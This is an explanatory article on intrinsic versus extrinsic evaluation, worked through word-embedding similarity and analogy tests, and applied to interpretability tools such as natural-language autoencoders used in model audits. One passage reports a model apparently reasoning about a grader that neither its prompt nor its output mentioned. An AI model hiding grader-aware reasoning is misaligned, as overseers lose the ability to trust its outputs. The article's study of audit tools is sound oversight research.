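# Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation: what word embeddings teach about judging interpretability and oversight tools

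## What is the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation?

An intrinsic evaluation scores a component of a larger system by a property of the component itself, while an extrinsic evaluation scores it by the result of a task that uses it. The distinction comes from natural language processing (NLP), where researchers spent years comparing the two kinds of score on word vectors. It also applies to the tools AI developers use to inspect and supervise their models, because many of these tools, like word vectors, can be scored quickly but take much longer to test for their intended purpose.

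A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A computer cannot tell from spelling alone that *van* and *truck* mean similar things, as Allen (2022) points out in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, so programs use vectors that lie close together when words have similar meanings. A learning algorithm goes through a large body of text and adjusts each word's vector until it helps to predict the words around it. Whoever runs the algorithm chooses the window size, which is the number of neighbouring words on each side that count as "around".

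Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, made nine sets of vectors from the same 3.8 billion words of English, with window sizes from 1 to 30, and scored every set on both intrinsic and extrinsic tests. One of the intrinsic tests was WordSim-353, a list of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Agreement with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.62 for the vectors with a window of 1 and 0.70 for those with a window of 30.

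For an extrinsic test, the researchers fed the vectors to a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The tagger was a small neural network that took in five words at a time. They kept the vectors fixed while the network learned, so that differences between the vectors would show in the results. The tagger labelled 96.9% of words correctly with the window-1 vectors and 95.3% with the window-30 vectors, which means it made about 50% more errors with the wide window. The narrow window is therefore the better choice for building a tagger, even though the wide one did better on the human ratings.

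### How to compute and compare the scores

A similarity test needs a measure of how close two vectors lie. The usual choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way, so their cosine is 1. Vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

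Chiu and colleagues computed the cosine for every word pair, ranked the pairs by it, and compared this ranking with the human one. For the comparison they used Spearman's rho, a rank correlation: a number from −1 to 1 that says how far two measures put the same items in the same order. When there are no ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Three methods of making word vectors, out of six that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) scored in *Evaluating Word Embedding Models*, give a small worked example. The similarity scores are on WordSim-353, multiplied by 100.

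| Method | Similarity score | Rank | Tagging accuracy | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ngram2vec | 74.2 | 1 | 94.11% | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| SGNS | 71.6 | 2 | 94.54% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GloVe | 59.7 | 3 | 93.32% | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5. With three items and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so a correlation across so few items is weak evidence. The items here are methods, whereas in WordSim-353 they are word pairs. Researchers rank the methods once by an intrinsic score and once by results in a task to check whether the intrinsic score predicts those results.

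### Systems and set-ups

The terms entered NLP through *Evaluating natural language processing systems* (Galliers and Spärck Jones, 1993), a University of Cambridge technical report published as a book in 1996, with a 1995 copyright date. Intrinsic criteria concern a system's objective, which is what its designers built it to produce. Extrinsic criteria concern its function, which is what it contributes to the "set-up" around it, meaning the system together with its users, its data and the purpose it serves. Galliers and Spärck Jones held that an evaluator has to consider the set-up to make sense of a score. King (1993), who adopted the term "set-up", observed that a system in isolation is rarely of interest once it has left the research stage.

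The book's example, which the workshop report *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation* quotes, is a translation program. Translation quality is an intrinsic criterion for the program, and how easily human editors can correct its output is an extrinsic one. When the program and its editors are evaluated together, how quickly they produce finished translations becomes an intrinsic criterion, and the extrinsic question is whether the translations are useful to, say, a scientist scanning foreign literature.

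The same measurement can therefore be intrinsic for one component and extrinsic for another. Tagging accuracy is extrinsic for the word vectors, because tagging is a task outside them, but intrinsic for the tagger, because its whole objective is to label words correctly. An extrinsic evaluation of the tagger would pass its labels to another program, such as a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and check whether the parses improved.

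An evaluation can involve people and still be intrinsic. In *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994), Spärck Jones describes an imaginary program called PlanS, which teaches architecture students to design houses and answers their typed questions. She classed a test of how fast students learn with PlanS as intrinsic, because the program and students together form a set-up whose purpose is fast learning. She classed a test of the typed-question interface alone as extrinsic. This test was much more expensive because it required a rival interface with menus, substitute students with the right training, and judges to rate the resulting house plans.

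Some researchers use these terms differently. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that explains what the parts of a language model do. They compared its explanations with those published by human experts and called this "extrinsic evaluation". Galliers and Spärck Jones would have called it intrinsic, because it checks the explanations against an answer key without putting them to use.

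### From training objective to effect in the world

One task often feeds another, so it is easier to think of evaluations as a chain than as two separate kinds. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, describe such a chain for a search engine with a component that breaks sentences into triples of subject, relation and object. An evaluator can compare the triples with an answer key, or swap in a different component and see whether the engine finds more correct answers. The evaluator can then time people using the engine in a laboratory. Finally, the developers can release it and see whether users come back. Each step measures something closer to what the developers care about, but takes more money and time and, after release, gives them less experimental control.

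Word vectors have such a chain, and so does the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a current safety tool that works on activations. An activation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes at some layer while processing an input. An NLA uses one model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training minimizes the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is the share of the variation across a set of activations that the reconstructions capture.

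Auditors use NLAs to check models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a case from the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers used NLAs to find instances where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although the prompt did not mention grading and the model's output did not acknowledge it.

| Level | Word vectors | Natural-language autoencoder |
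|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Predict the words that occur nearby | Rebuild an activation from its description |
| Property score | Agreement with human similarity ratings | Fraction of variance explained |
| Component task | Part-of-speech tagging | Tests that imitate parts of an audit |
| User's task | Finding a document with a search engine that relies on the tags | Finding out before release whether a model misbehaves |
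| Effect in the world | People get the information they need | Fewer harmful models in use |

The upper two levels of the table are further apart for word vectors than for NLAs. The algorithm that makes word vectors does not use the human ratings, so agreement with them is at least some independent evidence of the vectors' quality. For NLAs, the two levels are nearly the same, because developers validate the NLAs they release by the same quantity they train on, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes. A high fraction of variance explained therefore confirms that the training worked, but does not show whether an auditor would learn anything true from the descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* moves to the next level down by adding several evaluations designed to correspond to auditing tasks.

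An improvement at one level may or may not lead to an improvement at the next. Resnik and Lin describe pipelines in which every component does well but the final output is still poor, because each component passes its errors on. They also describe search engines that take a query in one language and look for documents in another. Their translation components do little better than word-for-word substitution, yet the engines work about as well as those that search in a single language, because documents contain enough repetition to make up for the bad translation.

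Spärck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, found a "hidden assumption" of this sort in speech recognition, and advised, "Don't look at the system, look at its role". The standard score was the share of words that a program transcribed wrongly, and researchers assumed that fewer wrong words would mean better results in whatever used the transcript. But a program that searches recordings normally discards words like *the* and *of* anyway, and once the transcripts are fairly good, the search method affects the results far more than the transcription does.

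### Three levels for explanations

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposes a similar three-level scale for evaluating methods that explain the decisions of machine-learning models. Each level requires more resources than the one before.

- **Functionally grounded** evaluation involves no people. A formal property stands in for the quality of the explanation, for example how few features it mentions.
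- **Human-grounded** evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict what the model will output for a given input.
- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts the explanation into real work. Doctors diagnose patients with its help, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors. An important baseline here, that is, a simple reasonable alternative to compare against, is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

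The functionally grounded level corresponds to the property score in the chain, and the application-grounded level to the user's task. The human-grounded level includes both intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation, since predicting a model's output is a small task while picking the nicer explanation is only a rating. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept formal properties where experiments with people have already validated them, where a method is still immature, or where such experiments would be unethical. They also ask that the evaluation match the claim, so a researcher who says a method helps in a particular application should test it there or in a closely related task. They left open which formal properties are good stand-ins for which applications. They proposed studying this with a large table of real tasks against methods, but conceded that every cell would require an expensive experiment.

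### Why researchers use intrinsic scores at all

Researchers usually choose intrinsic evaluation because of cost. Belz, in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?* (2009), reports that researchers routinely call extrinsic evaluation too slow and too expensive, and she grants that each new data set or group of systems incurs the full cost of an experiment again. A similarity test needs human raters only once, and a researcher can then rerun it in moments whenever the algorithm changes. But many extrinsic evaluations need no human participants either, which weakens the argument from cost. The tagging experiment needed only the people who had once labelled the test sentences, and Belz mentions a study that compared eight parsers by installing each in a search tool for biomedical texts. The parsers ranked in a different order there than on their standard accuracy scores.

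Intrinsic scores also help with diagnosis. If a search engine returns the wrong documents, the final result does not show which component failed. Resnik and Lin suggest testing a parser on human-supplied tags, then corrupting the tags step by step to see how sensitive the parser is to tagging errors.

The remaining attraction of an intrinsic score is that it does not depend on one application. People who publish word vectors cannot foresee every program that will use them, and a good result in tagging might be little guide to performance in translation. Spärck Jones drew the opposite conclusion from this in 1994, arguing that intrinsic evaluation is "of limited value" for general-purpose systems and that they should be tested extrinsically in a variety of environments. Walter disagreed in a 1998 review of *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, and thought that tests outside any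 task could identify the limits of a general-purpose system and so indicate which kinds of task would suit it. The results of Chiu and colleagues favour Spärck Jones, at least where the score is a single number. The wide window was better for matching human ratings and the narrow one for tagging, and no single score could have conveyed both.

Any score can also be judged by its reliability, meaning whether repeating the measurement gives the same result. In an example from Resnik and Lin, people who label words with fine-grained senses from the dictionary database WordNet agree with one another only 75% of the time, so it makes little sense to expect a program to match their labels 95% of the time. Some of the agreement between people is due to chance. Two people who flip coins to decide whether *bank* means a riverbank or a financial bank will agree half the time on average. Researchers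 therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance, A<sub>e</sub>, from the observed agreement, A<sub>o</sub>, and report (A<sub>o</sub> − A<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>e</sub>). For the two meanings of *bank*, where chance agreement is 50%, an observed agreement of 75% gives a score of 0.5.

Validity is whether a measurement tracks what it is meant to measure, and a reliable score can lack it. Belz cites an experiment in which doctors rated graphs of medical data above written descriptions of the same data, but made better diagnoses from the text. A proxy score is any measurement used in place of the outcome one cares about. The doctors' ratings were a fair record of what they liked but a poor proxy score for what helped them. Several proxy scores can also agree with one another without being valid. Belz reports another study, of 15 programs that generate descriptions of objects, in which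 eight intrinsic measures correlated strongly with one another. The same eight had either no significant correlation or a negative one with three measures of how well people performed a task using the descriptions.

A developer choosing among word vectors, or among tools for auditing a language model, will usually have the intrinsic scores first, because they take less work to get, and may never have the extrinsic ones. The developer therefore needs to know whether the option with the best intrinsic score also works best in use.

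## How were word vectors scored, and were the tests sound?

During the 2010s, researchers scored word vectors mainly with two intrinsic tests. The similarity test compares how the vectors rank word pairs by similarity with how people rank them. The analogy test checks whether arithmetic on the vectors of three words gives the right fourth word, as in "man is to woman as king is to queen". Critics found that vectors could do well on either test for reasons unrelated to what the test was meant to measure.

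### The similarity test

The similarity test is older than word vectors. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) traces it to 1965, when Rubenstein and Goodenough collected human ratings for 65 word pairs to test the distributional hypothesis, which holds that the contexts in which a word occurs are evidence of its meaning. Later lists are longer, but raters still give each pair a number, and the average is the pair's human score. On WordSim-353, which uses a scale from 0 to 10, *money* and *cash* score 9.15, *love* and *sex* 6.77, *lad* and *brother* 4.46, *development* and *issue* 3.97, and *stock* and *jaguar* 0.92.

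The vectors' score is Spearman's rho between the human order of the pairs and their order by cosine. Vectors that ranked the pair *love* and *sex* above *money* and *cash*, but otherwise kept these five pairs in the human order, would score 0.9.

Two other lists, MEN and SimLex-999, became standard. *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* (Bakarov, 2018) reports that MEN has 3,000 pairs, rated from 0 to 50 for relatedness. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) introduced a list of 999 pairs, rated by 500 paid native English speakers. Hill et al. made the list because they thought the older ones measured the wrong thing.

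They complained that the older lists mix up similarity and relatedness. A car is similar to a bike, since both have wheels and carry people, but only related to petrol, since the two often occur together. In WordSim-353, *coffee* and *cup* have a higher score than *car* and *train*, although coffee is a drink and a cup is a solid object. This is largely because raters were asked to score "similarity" on a scale whose top was defined as "very closely related", and were told to count opposites as similar. Vectors that correctly place *coffee* far from *cup* therefore score lower on the test.

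Association and similarity usually go together, so confusing them is easy to miss. Hill and colleagues took pairs from a word-association experiment, in which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind. They compared the strength of each association with the closeness of the two words in WordNet's hierarchy of concepts, and found a rank correlation of 0.65. But more than a tenth of the associated pairs were far apart in the hierarchy, including *refrigerator* and *food*, and *wiggle* and *giggle*, which mainly sound alike.

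A program needs similarity to build a thesaurus, while relatedness may be more useful for sorting articles by topic. Many researchers believed that wide context windows favour relatedness and narrow ones favour similarity. This would fit what Chiu and colleagues found, that a window of 30 words did better on WordSim-353 than a window of 1. However, Hill and colleagues found no evidence in their experiments that narrower windows model similarity better.

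Earlier researchers had tried to fix WordSim-353 by splitting it into similarity and relatedness subsets. Hill and colleagues thought this was not enough, because the similarity subset left out pairs that are related but dissimilar, the pairs on which vectors most often fail. SimLex-999 includes many such pairs, and the methods Hill and colleagues tested scored much lower on it than on the older lists.

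### Disagreement, small samples and tuning

Raters also disagree with one another. On WordSim-353 the average correlation between two raters is 0.611, and by 2012 one set of vectors had reached 0.713 against the averaged ratings. Researchers commonly treat agreement between people as the upper limit for a program, so the problem looked nearly solved. Hill and colleagues pointed out that the comparison may be unfair, because the vectors are compared with an average while each rater is compared only with another individual. Averaging removes much of the individual noise. If raters differ only by independent noise, a single rater should correlate with the average of many at about √0.611, or 0.78, which is higher than the vectors' score. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) reports a correlation between raters of 0.67 on SimLex-999, which had about 50 raters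 per pair.

Some of the disagreement may come from the task itself. Bakarov cites work that counted more than 50 linguistic, psychological and social factors that could bias the ratings. For example, raters get tired on long lists, and some words have personal or cultural associations.

Most of the lists are short. The ten that Faruqui and colleagues tabulate average about 781 pairs, but two large lists contain most of the pairs, and six have 353 or fewer. The smallest has 30. At that size, a measured correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so a difference of a few hundredths between two methods means little. Papers nevertheless presented such differences as progress, usually without a significance test. In 2015, Rastogi and colleagues calculated how large a difference had to be to count as significant, and found that improvements earlier papers had reported on the small lists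 were not. The required difference depends on the length of the list and on how similar the two methods' rankings are.

The lists also were not divided into parts for tuning and testing. A researcher might try several window sizes, keep the one with the highest score on WordSim-353, and report that score. The choice would partly reflect accidents of those 353 pairs. Faruqui and colleagues describe two remedies. A researcher can tune on one list and test on all the others, or split each list in two, although halving a short list makes the results less stable and harder to compare with other papers.

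Another weakness of cosine similarity is that it partly measures how common the words are. Schnabel and colleagues ranked words from most to least common and looked at the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each word. The neighbours' average rank was about 1,000 × r<sup>0.17</sup>, where r is the word's own rank. This gives about 2,190 for the 100th most common word and about 4,790 for the 10,000th. Words of similar frequency therefore lie closer together than their meanings warrant. Some vectors, called "hubs", also lie close to disproportionately many others, so they have high cosines with words of many different meanings.

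Finally, most methods give a word with several meanings only one vector, and most lists give each pair of words only one rating. *Bank* and *money* have a score of 8.5 in WordSim-353, which reflects the financial meaning of *bank*. Vectors built from texts about rivers would do badly on this pair even if they represented those texts perfectly.

### The analogy test

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, built a test from questions of the form "a is to b as c is to ?". The method subtracts the vector of a from the vector of b, adds the vector of c, and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result:

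answer = the word d with the highest cos(d, b − a + c)

The offset is the difference b − a. If the offset from *man* to *woman* is the same as the offset from *king* to *queen*, adding it to *king* should give *queen*.

The test set, later called the Google test set, has 8,869 semantic questions, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 syntactic ones, such as plurals and past tenses. The team wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into questions. For example, 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. An answer is correct only if it exactly matches the expected word, so a synonym counts as a mistake.

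The word vectors in this example are invented and all have the same length. For "man is to woman as king is to ?", the offset from *man* to *woman* is (−1, 2, 2) − (−2, 2, −1) = (1, 0, 3). Adding it to *king*, (2, 2, 1), gives (3, 2, 4).

| Word | Vector | Cosine with (3, 2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (2, 2, 1) | 0.87 |
| queen | (2, −1, 2) | 0.74 |
| woman | (−1, 2, 2) | 0.56 |
| man | (−2, 2, −1) | −0.37 |
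| apple | (1, −2, −2) | −0.56 |

The nearest word is *king*, so the formula on its own gives the wrong answer. But Mikolov and colleagues excluded the three question words, *man*, *woman* and *king*, from the search, as they mention in a parenthesis. The nearest remaining word is *queen*, which counts as correct.

Expanding the formula shows why c so often comes first. For vectors of length 1, the word with the highest cosine is the one with the highest value of

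cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)

When the candidate d is c itself, the last term is 1, the largest value a cosine can have. Another word can score higher only if its first two terms make up the difference. The expansion also shows that the analogy test combines three similarity scores, which is why Faruqui and colleagues held that their criticisms of the similarity test extend to it.

### What happens without the hidden rule

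Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the Google test set with the question words allowed as answers. The answer was c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%. He granted that a person solving an analogy would also rule out the question words, but objected that building this rule into the solver makes a correct answer poor evidence about how the vectors are arranged.

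Linzen kept the rule and compared the full method with simpler ones to find out how much the offset contributed. One baseline leaves out a and b and returns the nearest neighbour of c. It was right on 70% of plurals because the nearest neighbour of a singular noun is often its plural. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it got 45% right. So a good score on plurals may show only that singular nouns lie near their plurals.

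He repeated the comparison on three sets of vectors that differed only in window size. These scores are averages across question categories.

| Window | Full method | Nearest neighbour of c | Gain from the other two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 5 words | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 10 words | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The vectors with the narrowest window have the lowest score but the largest gain, so they offer the most evidence of consistent offsets. A researcher choosing by raw score would not have picked them. There are also large differences between categories that the averages don't show. The narrowest window scored 0.70 on verb forms such as *decrease* and *decreases*, against 0.44 for the widest, but only 0.42 on matching American cities with states, against 0.68. A single total over all questions is even more misleading, because almost a quarter of them come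 from one category, the capitals of the world.

Linzen's other control reversed each question. If *debug* is to *debugging* as *scream* is to *screaming*, the relation should hold just as well backwards, since the offset is the same with its sign changed. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, and from 90% to 53% for common capitals. The changes across categories correlated at 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline, which does not use the offset.

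Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same pattern on a harder test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). Its 40 relations, with 50 word pairs each, are divided equally among inflections (*student*, *students*), derived words (*bake*, *baker*), encyclopaedic facts (*Athens*, *Greece*) and lexical relations such as synonyms (*sofa*, *couch*). When the question words were allowed as answers, c was again the most likely answer. When they were excluded, as is usual, accuracy fell as the distance between c and the correct answer grew. No set of vectors can keep all related words close together, because each word belongs to many relations.

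Rogers and colleagues also tested whether the offset is the same from pair to pair. They tried to get from *marry* to *remarry* using the offsets of ten other pairs, such as *tell* and *retell*, one at a time. Only *apply* and *reapply* gave the right word. *Acquire* and *reacquire* gave *fiancée*, and several others gave *marries* or *marrying*.

The rule can also make a correct answer impossible. For example, *snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to *white*, but the rule excludes *white* as an answer. BATS contains several relations where this happens, including the colours of things and the languages of countries.

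### Why the sum stays closest to c

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, showed that an offset is typically about as long as a word vector, so adding it to c gives a point far from c. There are few words of any kind in that direction, and c remains the nearest word to that point. This rules out the explanation from Rogers and colleagues, who thought the offset was usually too small to move c towards a different word.

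Their analysis leads to a simple condition. Write o₁ for the offset b − a and o₂ for the true offset d − c, where d is the correct answer. For word vectors of length 1, c beats d whenever

o₁ · o₂ < 1 − cos(c, d)

The squared length of o₂ is 2(1 − cos(c, d)). If both offsets have the same length, the condition becomes cos(o₁, o₂) < 0.5, so the correct answer beats c only if the two offsets lie within 60 degrees of each other. In the invented example, their cosine is 0.3. Fournier and colleagues measured offsets in vectors from word2vec, the program that Mikolov's team released, and found average cosines of about 0.30 for inflections, 0.20 for encyclopaedic facts, 0.16 for derived words and 0.03 for lexical relations. Real offsets tend to point the same way, but on average their directions are far too different for the formula to work without the rule.

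With the same vectors, removing the rule cut accuracy on inflections from 68.6% to 9.9%. It slightly raised accuracy on encyclopaedic facts, from 19.8% to 20.3%, presumably because some of the correct answers there are words from the question.

### Biased analogies

The same rule affected a well-known argument about prejudice in word vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) takes its title from an analogy that the formula produced. Its questionnaire asked people to pick out stereotyped analogies and gave "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman" as an example. Readers could easily conclude that the vectors associated women with the home and men with professions.

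Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated such questions on widely used vectors trained on Google News, with and without the rule. Here *doctor* is b instead of c, but swapping the two does not change the sum.

| Question | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to ? | nurse | doctor |
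| man is to computer programmer as woman is to ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

Neither column is a sound measure of bias. With the rule, the program could not have answered *doctor* or *computer programmer*, even if the vectors had no bias. The unrestricted answers do not prove the absence of bias, because the formula tends to return a word from the question whatever the subject. When Nissim and colleagues lifted the rule on the Google test set, accuracy fell from 74% to 21%.

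Other choices also changed the answers. The 2016 paper used a second formula, which looks for pairs of words with a suitable offset, and searched only the 50,000 most common words. *Gynecologist* ranks 51,839th, so it could not appear, and the answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" was *midwife*. Nissim and colleagues got *nurse*, *doctors* or *gynecologist* with other cut-offs and settings.

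Researchers could also choose which answers to report. In the first version of a 2019 paper on racial and religious bias, Manzini and colleagues accidentally entered their question in the wrong order, but still found an offensive analogy by looking down the list of answers. They reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but the program had produced the analogy with the two groups exchanged. Nissim and colleagues object to using analogies to show that word vectors contain human biases. They do not dispute that the biases exist, and other tests provide better evidence of them.

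### What the tests did show

Part of the original claim held up once researchers added proper baselines. Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, pooled four collections into 152,251 questions. They scored each question by the reciprocal of the correct word's rank among the candidates (1 for first place, 0.5 for second) instead of counting only exact answers. They then subtracted what the correct word would have scored from its closeness to b or c alone. The arithmetic added an average of 0.345 for inflections, 0.420 for names, such as countries and their capitals, and 0.106 for derived words. It added nothing on average for other relations of meaning, although pairs of male and female words were an exception.

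Fournier and colleagues removed the influence of closeness in another way. They compared the offsets of true pairs, such as *France*–*Paris* and *China*–*Beijing*, with those of shuffled pairs, such as *France*–*Beijing* and *China*–*Paris*. Shuffled offsets can also be roughly parallel, because all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another. The vectors capture the relation "capital of" only if the true offsets are more parallel than the shuffled ones. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 means no regularity. The word2vec vectors scored 0.851 for inflections, 0.679 for derived words, 0.559 for encyclopaedic facts and 0.539 for lexical relations.

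This measure also changed the ranking of methods. On inflections, word2vec scored 68.6% on the usual analogy test, while Numberbatch, a set of vectors that draws on a database of general knowledge, scored 36.0%. On the new measure, Numberbatch scored higher, at 0.924 to word2vec's 0.851. The usual test had therefore correctly shown that regularities exist, but it was a poor guide to which vectors have more of them.

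Some researchers use word vectors to study meaning rather than to choose vectors for an application. Bakarov distinguishes engineers, who usually test vectors in tasks, from computational linguists, who borrow experiments from cognitive science to study meaning. In one such experiment, people read a word faster after a related word than after an unrelated one, and the researcher checks whether the cosines between the word vectors match the reading times. When the aim is to study meaning, a mismatch can be as informative as a match. Analogies have a similar use with language models. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, cites two studies in which models did worse on purely semantic analogies than on sets that included syntactic ones.

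Intrinsic tests can also explain why one method beats another. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze (2016), in *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations*, objected that a single similarity score for two whole vectors combines grammar, topic and much else. They instead trained a classifier to predict one property from a word's vector. In one experiment they generated 100,000 sentences of an artificial language and added 20 words that each occurred only once. The classifier predicted which of two kinds of context a word could appear in. It classified all 20 rare words correctly with vectors learned by neural networks, but did no better than chance with vectors built directly from counts. The counts for a word seen once contain only its two neighbours, whereas the networks had also learned which neighbours were interchangeable.

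Mikolov and colleagues believed that vectors with higher accuracy on their analogy questions should also be more useful in certain applications. Faruqui and colleagues advised developers choosing vectors for a particular program to compare them on the downstream task itself until someone found a better intrinsic test. They accepted that the rankings would differ from task to task, because different vectors capture different kinds of information.

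## Did the scores predict how well word vectors worked in tasks?

The scores mostly did not predict how well word vectors worked in tasks. In the best-known comparison, vectors that scored higher on most similarity tests did worse in all three tasks the researchers tried. Later intrinsic tests predicted performance well on some tasks, especially judging whether a review is positive or negative. No test did so for every task, partly because the vectors that work best in one task are often not the best in another.

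### Nine sets of vectors in three tasks

Chiu and colleagues compared nine sets of word vectors that differed only in window size. They scored each set on eight lists of word pairs and then used it in three tasks: part-of-speech tagging, chunking (dividing a sentence into noun phrases, verb phrases and so on) and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations). They measured performance on chunking and named-entity recognition with the F-score, which combines the share of the program's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds.

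For each pair of list and task, they computed Spearman's rho between the two rankings of the nine sets. Here is the calculation for WordSim-353 and chunking.

| Window | WordSim-353 | Rank | Chunking F-score | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6211 | 9 | 0.9143 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 | 0.6524 | 8 | 0.9070 | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.6658 | 7 | 0.9058 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.6732 | 6 | 0.9052 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
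| 8 | 0.6839 | 5 | 0.8982 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.6991 | 3 | 0.8821 | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.6994 | 2 | 0.8761 | 7 | −5 | 25 |
| 25 | 0.7002 | 1 | 0.8694 | 8 | −7 | 49 |
| 30 | 0.6981 | 4 | 0.8604 | 9 | −5 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 228, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 228) / (9 × 80) = 1 − 1368/720 = −0.90. The vectors that did best at chunking came last on WordSim-353.

Six of the eight lists had negative correlations with all three tasks.

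| Similarity list | Chunking | Named entities | Tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Rare Word | −0.42 | −0.19 | −0.40 |
| MTurk-287 | −0.57 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| YP-130 | −0.82 | −0.93 | −0.88 |
| MC-30 | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.90 |
| WordSim-353 | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| MEN | −0.98 | −0.83 | −0.97 |

The published table appears to contain copying errors for Rare Word and for YP-130 with tagging, so those four values come from a recalculation. The paper's discussion also names MTurk-287 as the second list with positive correlations, but based on the scores, it was MTurk-771.

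Chiu and colleagues concluded that a developer choosing among these vectors would do better to pick at random than to trust any of the six lists. A developer who knew about the correlation of −0.98 could use it by choosing the vectors with the lowest score, but they could only find out that the correlation was negative by running the tasks, which the similarity test was supposed to make unnecessary.

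### Topic and grammatical function

Chiu and colleagues attributed the result to what different window sizes capture. In the sentence "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a window of 1 around *discovers* contains *scientist* and *star*. A wider window adds *telescope*, which belongs to the same topic but is weaker evidence of how *discovers* is used. Narrow windows therefore tend to group words by grammatical function and wide windows by topic. All three tasks depend more on grammatical function than on topic.

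Most of the similarity lists also favor vectors that capture topic, because they give high scores to pairs of words that are related but not similar. SimLex-999 gives such pairs low scores, and the vectors' scores on it fell steadily as the window widened, from 0.34 with a window of 1 to 0.27 with a window of 30. Hill and colleagues, however, had found no such advantage for narrow windows.

As a check, Chiu and colleagues scored the vectors on the relatedness and similarity subsets of WordSim-353. Widening the window from 1 to 30 raised the score from 0.54 to 0.65 on the related pairs, but only from 0.75 to 0.78 on the similar ones. This fits the explanation, though not perfectly, because the narrowest window still had the lowest score on the similar pairs.

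### How far the result reaches

The experiment varied only the window size. Wang and colleagues objected that developers rarely choose between vectors that differ only in this setting, and that the conclusion might therefore be biased. If the explanation above is correct, window size is also the setting most likely to produce opposite results on similarity lists and labelling tasks, because widening the window improves the vectors for one and worsens them for the other.

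The choice of tasks matters for the same reason. Chiu and colleagues did not include a task such as sorting articles by topic, where wide windows might have helped. The rankings for chunking and tagging also differ only in the order of windows 4 and 5, a correlation of 0.98, so the three tasks are not three independent confirmations.

With only nine sets of vectors, a single set can also change a correlation greatly. The window-1 vectors were the best at chunking but the worst on MTurk-771. Without them, the correlation between MTurk-771 and chunking scores would be 0.83 instead of 0.28.

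Some of the differences that decided the rankings were tiny. The named-entity F-scores for windows 2, 4, 5 and 8 all lay between 0.8473 and 0.8475, so their order is close to arbitrary. The choice of window would probably matter even less in a program that adjusts its vectors during training, which Chiu and colleagues' network could not do.

The study is good evidence that word vectors with a high similarity score can do worse in tasks, and that using a different word list can reverse the conclusion. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens when the vectors come from different methods.

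### Different tasks, different winners

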